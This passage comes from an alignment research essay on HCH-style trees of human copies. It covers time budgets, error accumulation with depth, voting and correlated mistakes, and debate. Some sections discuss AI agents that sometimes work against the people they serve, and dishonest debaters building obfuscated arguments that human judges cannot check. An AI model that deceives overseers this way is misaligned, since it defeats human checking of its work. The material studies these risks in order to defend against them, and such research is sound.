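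For people, a threshold would depend on both the person and the time they have. Christiano himself put a four-year-old and an adult with only a few seconds below it. Yudkowsky was not sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each given one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* thought that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could probably match one scientist working for a year. The commenter was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would have about ten thousand times as much time in total. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two catching up on what the others have found and use the rest to add something. Scientists with ten minutes have no time to catch up, so they can only carry out small steps of a calculation that none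 of them understands. The commenter's rough guess was that a week is long enough but 30 minutes is too short.

Another commenter could easily imagine that even a week would be too short. Each scientist in turn would spend the seven days digesting the work so far and then vanish.

If catching up is what matters, Hugh's threshold probably differs by subject, depending on how much he has to absorb before he can add anything. He needs a few seconds of preparation to help with a long multiplication, and may need months to help with general relativity. Earlier copies can lower the threshold by writing good summaries, but only for things they know how to summarize.

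### When copies can replace time

All copies start with everything Hugh knew when the tree began. A copy can share what it learns after that only by writing it down. So extra copies are a good substitute for extra time when a question mostly needs what Hugh already knows, plus facts that fit into short reports.

Suppose Hugh wants to buy a house and would consider 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each. He wants to check 30 things about every neighbourhood, such as safety, prices and whether he could walk to the shops. That makes 180,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, they would take him more than 20 years of full-time work. A tree can give every check to a separate copy. Another 6,000 copies each read 30 one-line reports and write a summary of one neighbourhood, and further copies compare the summaries two at a time until one neighbourhood is left.

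This tree has a depth of 14, because 6,000 neighbourhoods need 13 rounds of comparisons. If every copy compared ten summaries at once, the depth would fall to five, but each copy would have more to read. A few minutes per copy could be enough in both versions. A copy who looks up house prices in one neighbourhood doesn't need to know anything about the others, and Hugh would have used much the same information if he had done all the checks himself.

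The tree loses some of what Hugh would learn about his own preferences over 20 years of looking at houses. After his fortieth noisy street, he might realize how much he cares about quiet and go back to places he had rejected. A copy in the tree who notices this can mention it in a report, but it only makes a difference if a copy higher up sees that it matters and orders another round of checks.

Translation is harder to divide, as Christiano acknowledged when discussing an example from the researcher Wei Dai. People who learned French from thousands of examples can often hear that a phrase is wrong without being able to say why. They can apply this knowledge only to a sentence in front of them, so the translation gets worse if no copy sees the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that after enough splitting, the tree might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

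In that example, the damage comes from limiting what each copy sees, not from a lack of time, since anyone can read a sentence in seconds. A time budget causes similar damage when a skill takes longer than the budget to develop. Someone who has spent a month translating a novel has a feel for the narrator's voice. If 400 copies each translate one page in 15 minutes, none of them gets that feel, and a memo about the voice can only include what some copy managed to put into words.

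Christiano has also given a mathematical example in which no number of copies can replace a little extra time. Suppose someone reads Hugh a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and his brain then produces a one or a zero. The rule is random, so the results for short strings can't be used to predict those for longer ones, and the only way to find a result is to read Hugh the whole string. Copies who live for N seconds can handle strings of N digits, but even a billion of them would be no help with a string of N + 1 digits, which a single Hugh with one more second could answer.

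Whether this matters depends on what the rule contains. If the rule is only noise, any other noise would work as well. Christiano was most concerned about rules that contain useful skills, such as making accurate predictions, because a system without those skills might lose to its competitors. He worried less about rules that contain details of Hugh's values, since an AI system could stay under human control and learn those details later.

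That reassurance doesn't help if the tree is a definition. Suppose some of what Hugh would value only becomes clear to him after two days with a question. A tree of copies who live for one day will leave it out, and no later stage can add it. How much moral and philosophical reflection works like this is a separate question.

### Ten minutes per person

In 2018, Ought tested very short time budgets with real people. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a web app in which people take turns working on a shared problem. Each person has a strict time limit, for example ten minutes, and can either split the problem up or continue where the last person stopped. Buck Shlegeris, who had the original idea, expected the game to be impossible with ten seconds per person and quite a bit easier with two weeks.

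From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers played the game with problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and working code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player got the notes and code so far, worked for ten minutes, and passed the updated version on to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A chain of players ended when one of them found the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

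Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work, or 288 turns of ten minutes. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would have been enough for 32 problems.

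This is a poor result for the relay, but the comparison is rough. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so the solo times are estimates. Many chains ended early because the players who did most of the work were spread over 40 problems. Players might also have improved with practice. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" on problems like these. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor result.

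The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, they came within 0.00000001 of the correct answer. The longest chain, 41 people working on Pandigital Step Numbers, made substantial progress but failed because one line of code still had a mistake in it when the last player finished. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was barely enough for that.

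One participant described the same difficulty. On some problems, they opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases they needed the full ten minutes just to read it. Their best turns began with a small, self-contained job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and they could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

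Long notes leave later players less time to think. Suppose each player adds half a minute of reading to the notes, and everyone has to read all of them. With ten minutes each, the twenty-first player has no time left to think, and the chain has produced 105 minutes of thinking. With an hour each, the chain can continue for 120 players and produces about 60 hours. Giving each person six times as long yields about 35 times as much thinking, because more players have time to think and each has more of it on average.

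Players can escape this limit if someone shortens the notes. One reader suggested telling one player in every few to do nothing but organize the document for the next players, and the participant remembered that players in at least one chain had come up with this idea. Players also began to label their notes so others would know what to skip. Shortening the notes takes whole turns, though, and somebody has to judge which failed attempts might still be useful.

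Copies of Hugh would have an advantage over these players, who had to make sense of strangers' notes. Hugh knows his own habits, and the participant compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break. But relay players could always see the original problem, while a copy deep in a tree might not. The experiment shows how easily reading can use up a short turn, even on problems that one person could solve in an hour or so, but because of these differences we can't infer how well a tree of copies would do with ten minutes each.

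An experiment with AI agents suggests that inherited notes may also matter less when people have more time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared an agent that kept its memory from earlier tasks with one that started each task afresh, under time limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. With more time, memory improved the agent's first solution by more but its final result by less, perhaps because the agent without memory could catch up by exploring for itself. The experiment had only three repetitions at each time limit. If people are similar, short-lived copies depend most on other copies' notes but have the least time to read them.

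### Tasks that come already divided

People can do short pieces of work very well when someone else has found a good way to divide the task. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 people simple tasks, both whole and split into small steps. Each person did one kind of task both ways, with and without interruptions.

Forty-two people added up the ten prices on a receipt, either all at once or by adding one price at a time to a running total. Another 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version, they saw two lines at a time, selected using a standard sorting procedure, and chose the one with more odd numbers. The remaining 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook, either as a single recording or in five parts divided at natural pauses.

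People made fewer errors on all three tasks when the work came in small steps, but they took longer overall. Without interruptions, adding up the receipt took about 42 seconds longer in the split version, partly because people had to type in every subtotal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing these down may have helped, since people no longer had to hold everything in their heads. When asked about difficulty, 77 percent of people on average preferred the split version.

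Transcription was the only task that did not take significantly longer when split into pieces. People given the whole recording already paused it to work in parts, so splitting the task changed little about how they worked.

For Hugh's tree, this means small pieces need not make his work worse and may make it better, though it would take longer. But the experiment left out most of what makes short budgets hard, because the researchers chose the steps in advance and the same person did all of them. Nobody had to find a decomposition or catch up on another person's work, while relay players had to do both within their ten minutes. Cheng and colleagues also note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along, and that splitting may not help with a task small enough to hold in memory, such as sorting three lines.

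### What more hours add

Much of the recent evidence on longer time limits comes from AI agents, because researchers can easily run the same agent again with a different limit. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of Hugh's, so the exact times don't carry over to people. But the results give some idea of why extra time helps only in some cases.

One reason is that some things can only be learned by trying. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an AI model called Kimi K3 wrote tasks that had to be neither too easy nor too hard for a second model. Its average score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes per assignment to 0.541 with 180 minutes. The main improvement was in matching the tasks' difficulty to the second model. Kimi K3 couldn't work out by reasoning how hard a draft would be for that model, so it had to run the model on the draft, look at the result and adjust.

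Extra time helps less when someone has run out of ideas. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gave two models twelve hours to improve their solutions to a task based on a dungeon-exploration game. Claude Opus 4.8 had a best score of 7.9 after two hours, 11.3 after six and 17.1 after ten. GPT-5.4 led after two hours, with 9.3, but only reached 9.9 after twelve. Someone comparing them at two hours would have picked the model that finished behind. For the same reason, it would be risky to judge what Hugh could do in a day from his first two hours.

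*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no evidence that longer runs produced better work when nine AI agents tackled research problems based on 15 papers. The agent with the longest typical run, 19.5 hours, was among the weakest. However, the paper didn't test the effect of giving the same agent more or less time. An agent may take longer because it is struggling, and if so, the result is little guide to what extra hours would do for an agent that is working well.

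When Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with human experts, they limited each participant to one graphics processor, up to 40 hours of computing on it, up to 120 hours in total, and one experiment at a time. They did not treat this as equivalent to using more processors for less time. More processors let a researcher run more experiments in each round, but only a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

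Hugh's copies can learn from each other's results only by working one after another, so each must read the earlier results before starting. This reading takes little of a copy's time if it has a day, but may take all of it if it has only 15 minutes.

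## How mistakes add up with depth, and when checking contains them

A copy who barely has time to read its helpers' answers has no time to check them, so it repeats their mistakes in its own answer. In a deep tree, this can ruin the final answer even if Hugh is very careful.

### Trees without checking

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake, independently of the others. Each copy above the last level consults three helpers, nobody checks anything, and any mistake makes the root's answer wrong. The chance that all N copies in a tree avoid mistakes is 0.99^N, so the tree fails with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

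| Depth | Copies | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 13 | 12% |
| 3 | 40 | 33% |
| 4 | 121 | 70% |
| 5 | 364 | 97% |

Hugh alone is right 99 percent of the time, but at depth five his tree is almost always wrong. With more careful copies, the same problem appears at a greater depth. If they make a tenth as many mistakes, the tree can have about two more levels at the same risk, because two levels multiply the number of copies by roughly nine.

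In *Odds Law*, a mathematical theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, Aksu (2026) proves that when every step must be right and errors are independent, the reliability of the whole is the product of the steps' reliabilities.

The one percent figure is only an illustration. Experiments that varied the depth of a tree come later. Real mistakes often don't change the final decision. If a copy overestimates the price of a tram by two percent, the root will probably still choose the same transit system.

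### Catching mistakes on the way up

Now let each copy notice a mistake in an answer it receives with probability c, the checking rate, and correct whatever it notices. A mistake made k levels below the root has to get past k copies, which happens with probability (1 − c)^k. There are b^k copies on that level, and each makes a mistake with probability e. Adding up all the levels, the expected number of mistakes in the root's answer is

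e × [1 + b(1 − c) + (b(1 − c))² + … + (b(1 − c))^d].

The table gives this number for b = 3 and e = 1%.

| Depth | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2/3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 295 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

With c = 0.8, the total stays below 0.025 however deep the tree is, but with c = 0.5 it keeps growing with depth. The total stays bounded only if b(1 − c) is below one, meaning that a copy lets through less than one mistake on average when each of its helpers makes one. This requires a checking rate above two thirds with three helpers and above 0.9 with ten. In cousin_it's tree, where every copy has ten helpers, a checking rate of 0.8 would leave about ten mistakes in the root's answer.

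The expected number of mistakes overstates the chance of failure, because a single failed answer can contain several mistakes. If a check either catches everything wrong with an answer or misses it all, the tree with c = 0.5 fails 18 percent of the time at depth five and 52 percent at depth nine. As depth increases further, the failure rate levels off at about 77 percent. Checking at this rate keeps failure from becoming certain, but Hugh would still do far better alone, at least on questions he can answer without help.

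Less time probably raises the error rate e and lowers the checking rate c. Suppose copies with a day have an error rate of 1% and a checking rate of 0.8, while copies with 15 minutes have 3% and 0.5. At depth five, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.024 to 0.62. The higher error rate accounts for a factor of three and the lower checking rate for a factor of almost nine.

A short time budget can lower c even if Hugh checks each answer just as well as before. On the earlier assumptions about reading and writing, a copy with 15 minutes and three helpers has four minutes left over. If checking an answer takes two minutes and catches 80 percent of mistakes, the copy can check only two of the three answers, and doing so leaves it no time to think about its own question. The average checking rate is then 0.53, and b(1 − c) is 1.4, so mistakes multiply from level to level.

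The formula leaves out false alarms. A copy who rejects every answer has a perfect checking rate but is useless, because he rejects the correct answers too. Aksu's rule accounts for both missed mistakes and false alarms. If a checker accepts correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, his acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α. Suppose Hugh accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1, his acceptance raises them to about 43 to 1. A second, independent check with the same acceptance rates would raise them to about 203 to 1. If he accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, his acceptance doesn't change the odds.

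### Voting on the answer

A copy can ask three helpers the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer instead of checking one helper's work. If each helper is independently wrong with probability x, the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. For x = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or about 1/34 of the error rate for a single answer.

The copy who counts the votes can make a mistake too. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, gives the error rate when the count comes out wrong with probability ε:

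f(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If levels of voting follow one another, x settles at a value that further voting can't improve.

| Error rate of each vote count (ε) | Lowest error rate that repeated voting can maintain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 1/6 | 50% |

At an error rate of one sixth, the result of a vote is always less reliable than the individual votes, and repeated voting reduces the result to chance.

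The mathematician John von Neumann discovered this limit in 1952 while studying how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. He alternated levels that compute with levels that take a three-way majority. According to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003), von Neumann proved that this works if each part fails less than 0.73 percent of the time, and noted that it can't work if each part fails one sixth of the time or more. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that one sixth is the exact limit for any "formula" whose parts have three inputs. A formula is a circuit in which each part sends its output to only one other part. Hugh's tree has the same shape, because each copy reports only to the copy who asked.

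Parts with more inputs have a higher limit. Evans and Schulman's formula gives about 23 percent for five inputs and 30 percent for nine. The exact limit is still unknown for circuits whose parts can send their output to several others, as Yang (2024) explains in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*.

The analogy between circuits and people is loose. A logic gate outputs only one bit, while Hugh can write down his reasons, and the copy above him can notice when they don't make sense. So an error rate of one sixth is not a sharp limit for Hugh. But a tree of his copies has the same basic problem as a circuit, because the parts that correct mistakes also make them.

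Pippenger proved that correction takes levels as well as parts. If each part has k inputs and fails with probability ε, a deep formula needs at least

log k / log((1 − 2ε)k)

times as many levels as it would need without failures, apart from a fixed allowance. With three inputs, this means about 2 percent more levels when ε is 1% and 25 percent more when it is 10%. These are minimums, and von Neumann's method needs more. By Pippenger's estimate for very small error rates, it spends roughly one level in six on correction when each part fails once in a million times.

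Correcting mistakes this way is awkward in a tree with a fixed last level, because it uses levels that could otherwise split up questions. If every other level of a depth-nine tree only takes votes, about half the levels remain for splitting up questions. A copy could instead put each of its three questions to three helpers itself, which adds no levels but leaves it with nine answers to read. On the earlier assumptions this takes 23 minutes, so a copy with a day could easily do it, but a copy with 15 minutes could not.

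Voting at every step works very well under good conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system sampled at least three answers for each move, chose between them by voting, and made no errors. Without voting, even a model that errs once in ten thousand moves would make about a hundred mistakes. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each round of voting, as expected if errors are nearly independent, although a few moves took notably more rounds than the rest. A simple rule determines every move in this puzzle, so all correct answers agree and wrong answers are rarely plausible, which isn't the case for Hugh's questions about how to weigh the near future.

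### Mistakes that every copy makes

The results on voting require errors to be independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one person. If Hugh is deterministic, three copies who get the same question under the same conditions write the same answer, so their vote is always unanimous and never corrects an error.

If Hugh's answers vary randomly, voting removes the part of his error that differs between copies. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which, with probability q, a shared failure makes all the voters more likely to err. Whether or not that failure occurs, they err independently of one another. Suppose one question in a hundred contains a trap that fools 90 percent of Hugh's copies, and on other questions each copy errs one time in a hundred. A single copy is then wrong 1.9 percent of the time, and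 a majority of three is wrong 1.0 percent of the time. A majority of nine, or even of a million, is still wrong 1.0 percent of the time, because nearly all the copies vote for the same wrong answer on the trap question.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the same kind of floor in a different model, where errors can be correlated to any degree. Aksu proves that a floor appears only if the shared cause can push voters below an even chance of being right. If the trap fooled 40 percent of copies, a large enough vote would still overcome it.

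Correlation also limits how much a crowd is worth. For N voters whose average pairwise correlation is ρ, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where p is the chance that one voter is right. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred voters have the same variance as 4.8 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than five.

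Such correlations can be strong in language models. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individuals would vote, and ran each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama for 84 to 90 percent. Five runs were no better than one for the group the models represented worst.

Even different models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

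People's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight general-knowledge questions and then had to make a second, different guess for each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later.

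But averaging one person's guesses can stop helping as they gain expertise. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's guesses helped, and averaging different people's guesses helped more. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, but averaging their own guesses no longer helped because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Hugh's copies all start from the same moment, so they have even less reason to differ than one person asked twice, three weeks apart.

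Checking suffers from the same problem. In the multiplication of 351 by 5019, a copy might return 250,590 instead of 250,950. "Casting out nines", a quick way to check arithmetic, compares the remainders after dividing by nine. Swapping two digits never changes that remainder, so this check can't catch the mistake. If every copy of Hugh learned to check sums this way at school, his checking rate may be 0.9 for most slips and zero for swapped digits. With three helpers per copy, the swapped digits would accumulate with depth as if nobody checked.

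A tree of a billion Hughs has far fewer than a billion independent opinions. Hugh can create some variety by phrasing a question in several ways, asking one copy to assume that the first answer is wrong, or having one estimate costs from the budget and another from similar projects. This helps only with blind spots that a different approach can reveal. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that even in ordinary groups, voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence, and they criticize the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

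If the aim is to define Hugh's judgment, it isn't clear that we should want to remove everything the copies have in common. Some of what they share may be mistakes and some may be Hugh's own preferences, and voting among the copies can't show which is which. For example, if they all undervalue quiet streets because Hugh has never lived on a noisy one, he would want that mistake corrected, but if they all prefer trams to buses, that may just be what he likes.

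### Reliability amplification

Majority voting also needs answers that can match. Two good essays on transit policy will be worded differently, so there may be no majority to count. In 2016, Christiano proposed a method for such cases, which he called reliability amplification. He was considering AI agents rather than human copies, and a worse failure than an arithmetic mistake. With a small probability ε, an agent stops trying to help and works against the people it should serve. If a decision depends on ten agents and each has a one percent chance of failing this way, the decision goes wrong almost 10 percent of the time.

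In his remedy, three agents first discuss the question. Each then proposes an action, and all three take an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of proposals. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If ε is 1 percent, two or more of the three agents are bad only 0.03 percent of the time, and exactly one is bad about 3 percent of the time. In those cases, picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about 1 percent, the same as for a single agent. So the vote helps only if the two good agents can recognize each other's proposals as good more often than chance. If they let the bad proposal win only one time in ten, the total falls to about 0.3 percent.

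Christiano gave an example in which no amount of voting gets the failure rate below 1 percent. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others. To do better, the good agents need to reach a consensus as well as vote.

Longer tasks make this harder. Three agents may each come up with a different plan, and after the vote, only the agent who proposed the winning plan knows how to carry it out. If that agent fails at the next step, the other two can't take over. Christiano's answer was that the agents must develop a shared plan detailed enough for any of them to continue. For Hugh's copies, this means writing down what would otherwise stay in one copy's head, as the relay players had to do.

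The scheme also needs agents of about equal ability, since two good agents can't match a much smarter bad one. Copies of Hugh easily meet this condition, but finding enough time is harder. Besides working on the question, each copy must explain its own proposal and criticize two others, and Christiano was unsure whether one could make up for the lost thinking. An hour of discussion is a small part of the time available to a copy with a day, but a copy with 15 minutes can't take part.

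One reader noticed that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If a question makes most copies fail, voting makes failure more likely. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem and grouped them with deliberate attacks.

Decomposition makes the system more capable and less reliable, while voting does the opposite. Christiano worked out when the two together can improve both. Let one round of decomposition raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′. Let one round of voting divide the failure rate by R and lower capability by Δ. To undo the damage from m rounds of decomposition, one needs m × log R′ / log R rounds of voting. Capability still rises overall if

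Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Suppose each round of decomposition adds 3 units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 4, as roughly happens when a copy gains three helpers and nobody checks. Ten rounds add 30 units and multiply the failure rate by about a million. If each vote divides the failure rate by 10 and lowers capability by 2 units, seven votes are enough to bring the failure rate back to its starting level, leaving a net gain of 16 units. If each vote only halves the failure rate, it takes 20 votes, which lower capability by 40 units and leave the system less capable than a single agent.

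Voting helps more if it reduces the failure rate from ε to roughly ε², as a perfect consensus would. When ε is small enough, one vote then corrects the errors from many rounds of decomposition. Christiano thought the weaker condition was plausible but far from certain. Nobody has measured these quantities for copies of a person, and "units of capability" have no agreed meaning for questions about what Hugh values. The condition still shows why time matters. Short time budgets raise R′ because copies make more mistakes, lower R because copies have less time to recognize a good proposal, and raise Δ because discussion takes up a larger share of their time.

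### The copy at the top

Every formula so far has a term that checking can't reduce. The root has nobody above it to catch its mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes never falls below e.

If the root's mistakes are random slips, an easy solution is to run the whole tree three times and use a mechanical rule to pick the majority answer, at least for questions with short answers. Such a rule is trivial to include in a definition and adds no mistakes of its own.

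John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a problem this would not solve. Suppose Hugh knows too little about a field to tell real experts from prestigious frauds. He probably can't tell who could distinguish them either, so asking more copies only moves the problem down a level. Likewise, if the root fails to convey what it wants, the copies below may correctly answer the wrong question, and they have no source more authoritative than the root to consult.

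Wentworth also doubted that extra safeguards would fix the tree, because Hugh must first know which safeguards he needs. If he overlooks an important question, a list of answers to his other questions won't reveal the gap. Running three trees won't reveal it either, because all three roots are likely to overlook the same question.

A defender of HCH replied that the root shouldn't split up a hard question, but could pass it on unchanged to something like a scientific community. Some teams of copies would try different approaches, while others would criticize their work, summarize it or look for ambiguities in the question. The tree could devote more than 99 percent of its effort to catching mistakes, since HCH is a definition and doesn't have to be efficient. The defender also thought comparisons with real bureaucracies were misleading, because their employees have different goals and somebody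 has to pay for the error correction.

Wentworth answered that a question written in English is already an approximation of what someone wants to know. Software engineers often build the wrong thing even after a client has explained the whole problem. Wentworth wanted a complete list of the safeguards in advance, while the defender thought that no such list was possible and that this was the reason for using people. They disagreed mainly about whether a carefully chosen team, with a couple of weeks and a tree to consult, would find out what it needed to do.

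The reply seems to handle ambiguity well, because Hugh's copies share his vocabulary and memories and can ask what he meant more easily than a software company can ask a client. It handles blind spots less well, because everyone in a scientific community of Hugh's copies has the same ones. The root must also read the community's final report and decide whether to believe it. A root with a few weeks could question the report closely and ask for a second opinion on the weakest points, but one with 15 minutes would mostly have to trust it.

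Wentworth admitted that the same argument applies to anyone's own thinking, since nobody can check for considerations they would never notice. He therefore saw a special role for simulating one long period of reflection, which does as well as we would have done anyway. This is a tree with depth zero and a very large time budget, so his objection is a reason to keep trees shallow but not to shorten thinking time.

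### Flaws that nobody can locate

Local checking can also fail when every copy is honest and careful. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran into this problem in *Debate update* while testing debate with human participants. People who knew physics debated physics questions, and judges who knew little physics decided who had won. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can say where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

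Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Efficient tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater says that it has no factors and divides this claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One part must be false, but knowing which would be a step towards finding the factors. The debater can divide each part again and again, and almost every piece will be true.

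The same trick works without huge numbers. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and assert both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. If the debater defends each assertion in the same way for ten levels, the result is 1,024 statements, only one of them false. A judge who checks one at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

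A judge can't simply reject long arguments where a single error would be fatal, because honest arguments often look the same. In one honest physics argument, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the whole argument doesn't solve this, because an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps of its own while the version a human could check is too long to produce.

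It is unclear how common the problem is. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that they had written and reviewed a number of such arguments, but had not firmly established by experiment that the strategy works in general. Barnes was still pessimistic about it.

Hugh's tree has no dishonest debater, but a copy can divide a question badly by accident. Commenting on the results, Barnes described the equivalent for a model trained to imitate such a tree as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. It is often impossible to tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

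If the tree is only a definition, unpacking it takes no resources. With enough levels, some leaf would get a range small enough to search and would find a factor of RSA-2048. But halving the range down to single numbers would take about a thousand levels. In cousin_it's tree, each of the billion leaves would have a range far too large to search. Nearly all of them can truthfully say that their range probably contains no factor. If the copies above them pass on only "probably none", the root concludes that RSA-2048 is prime.

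The copies could avoid this by reporting probabilities. Suppose each leaf knows that the number isn't prime but not where its smaller factor lies. It can report a one-in-a-billion chance that the factor is in its range. The root adds up a billion such chances and gets 1, so it knows a factor exists even though nobody has found it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme based on a similar idea. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and gains points if it is right. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false, which leaves the prover with almost nothing to gain.

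The estimator can thus beat a false argument, on average, without finding the flaw. However, its effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the guarantee suits narrow trees. The scheme also rejects some true arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most some small number, then the answer to the main claim may change with at most ρ times that probability. (A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition after the researchers found an error in their main theorem.)

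For example, suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 no matter how many studies there are. If only 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, a single wrong one overturns it, so ρ = 50.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same quantity in a simpler scheme. One debater divides the claim into subclaims, and the other either shows that the division is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to examine further. At each level, a well-chosen subclaim has at least a 1/ρ chance of being false, so the chance that every subclaim chosen over d levels is false is at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4, this minimum is one in 64 at depth three, one in 1,024 at depth five and about one in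 262,000 at depth nine.

Repeating the debate often enough will therefore catch the lie, with far less work than examining the whole tree. With 99 subclaims at each step, a tree of depth five has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. But Li and colleagues also prove that no scheme can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box. Even for stable arguments, the work of checking grows exponentially with depth unless ρ is one.

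Stability also applies to Hugh's tree. If any wrong answer from b helpers spoils a copy's answer, ρ is b, which is why failures multiplied so quickly in the tree without checking. If the copy instead weighs 99 pieces of evidence and two thirds of them point the same way, ρ is 4. The resulting bound on the failure rate holds even when the helpers' mistakes are correlated. But with an error rate of 1% and ρ = 4 at every level, the bound is 21% at depth two, 85% at depth three, and too weak to be useful beyond that.

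If mistakes are independent, a copy who weighs a lot of evidence will do much better than this worst case. If mistakes are fully shared, ρ can't be less than one, because a copy who relies on the helpers is wrong whenever they are. Only a check that doesn't share the helpers' blind spot can reduce such errors, so weighing more of their answers doesn't help.

Some questions are sensitive to small mistakes however Hugh divides them. If his reasons for choosing each of two transit systems are almost evenly balanced, one mistaken copy can change which system the tree recommends. More careful checking makes this less likely. The root could also report that the two systems are about equally good, and a small mistake would not change that answer.

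## Experiments that varied the depth of a tree

Predicting how mistakes spread through Hugh's tree requires knowing how often a copy errs and how often it notices an error, and nobody knows either rate. The nearest evidence comes from trees that researchers have built, first with people and more recently with language models.

### Movie reviews, one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a report on an experiment that tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one piece of it. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's movie reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotes from the review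 to rebut it.

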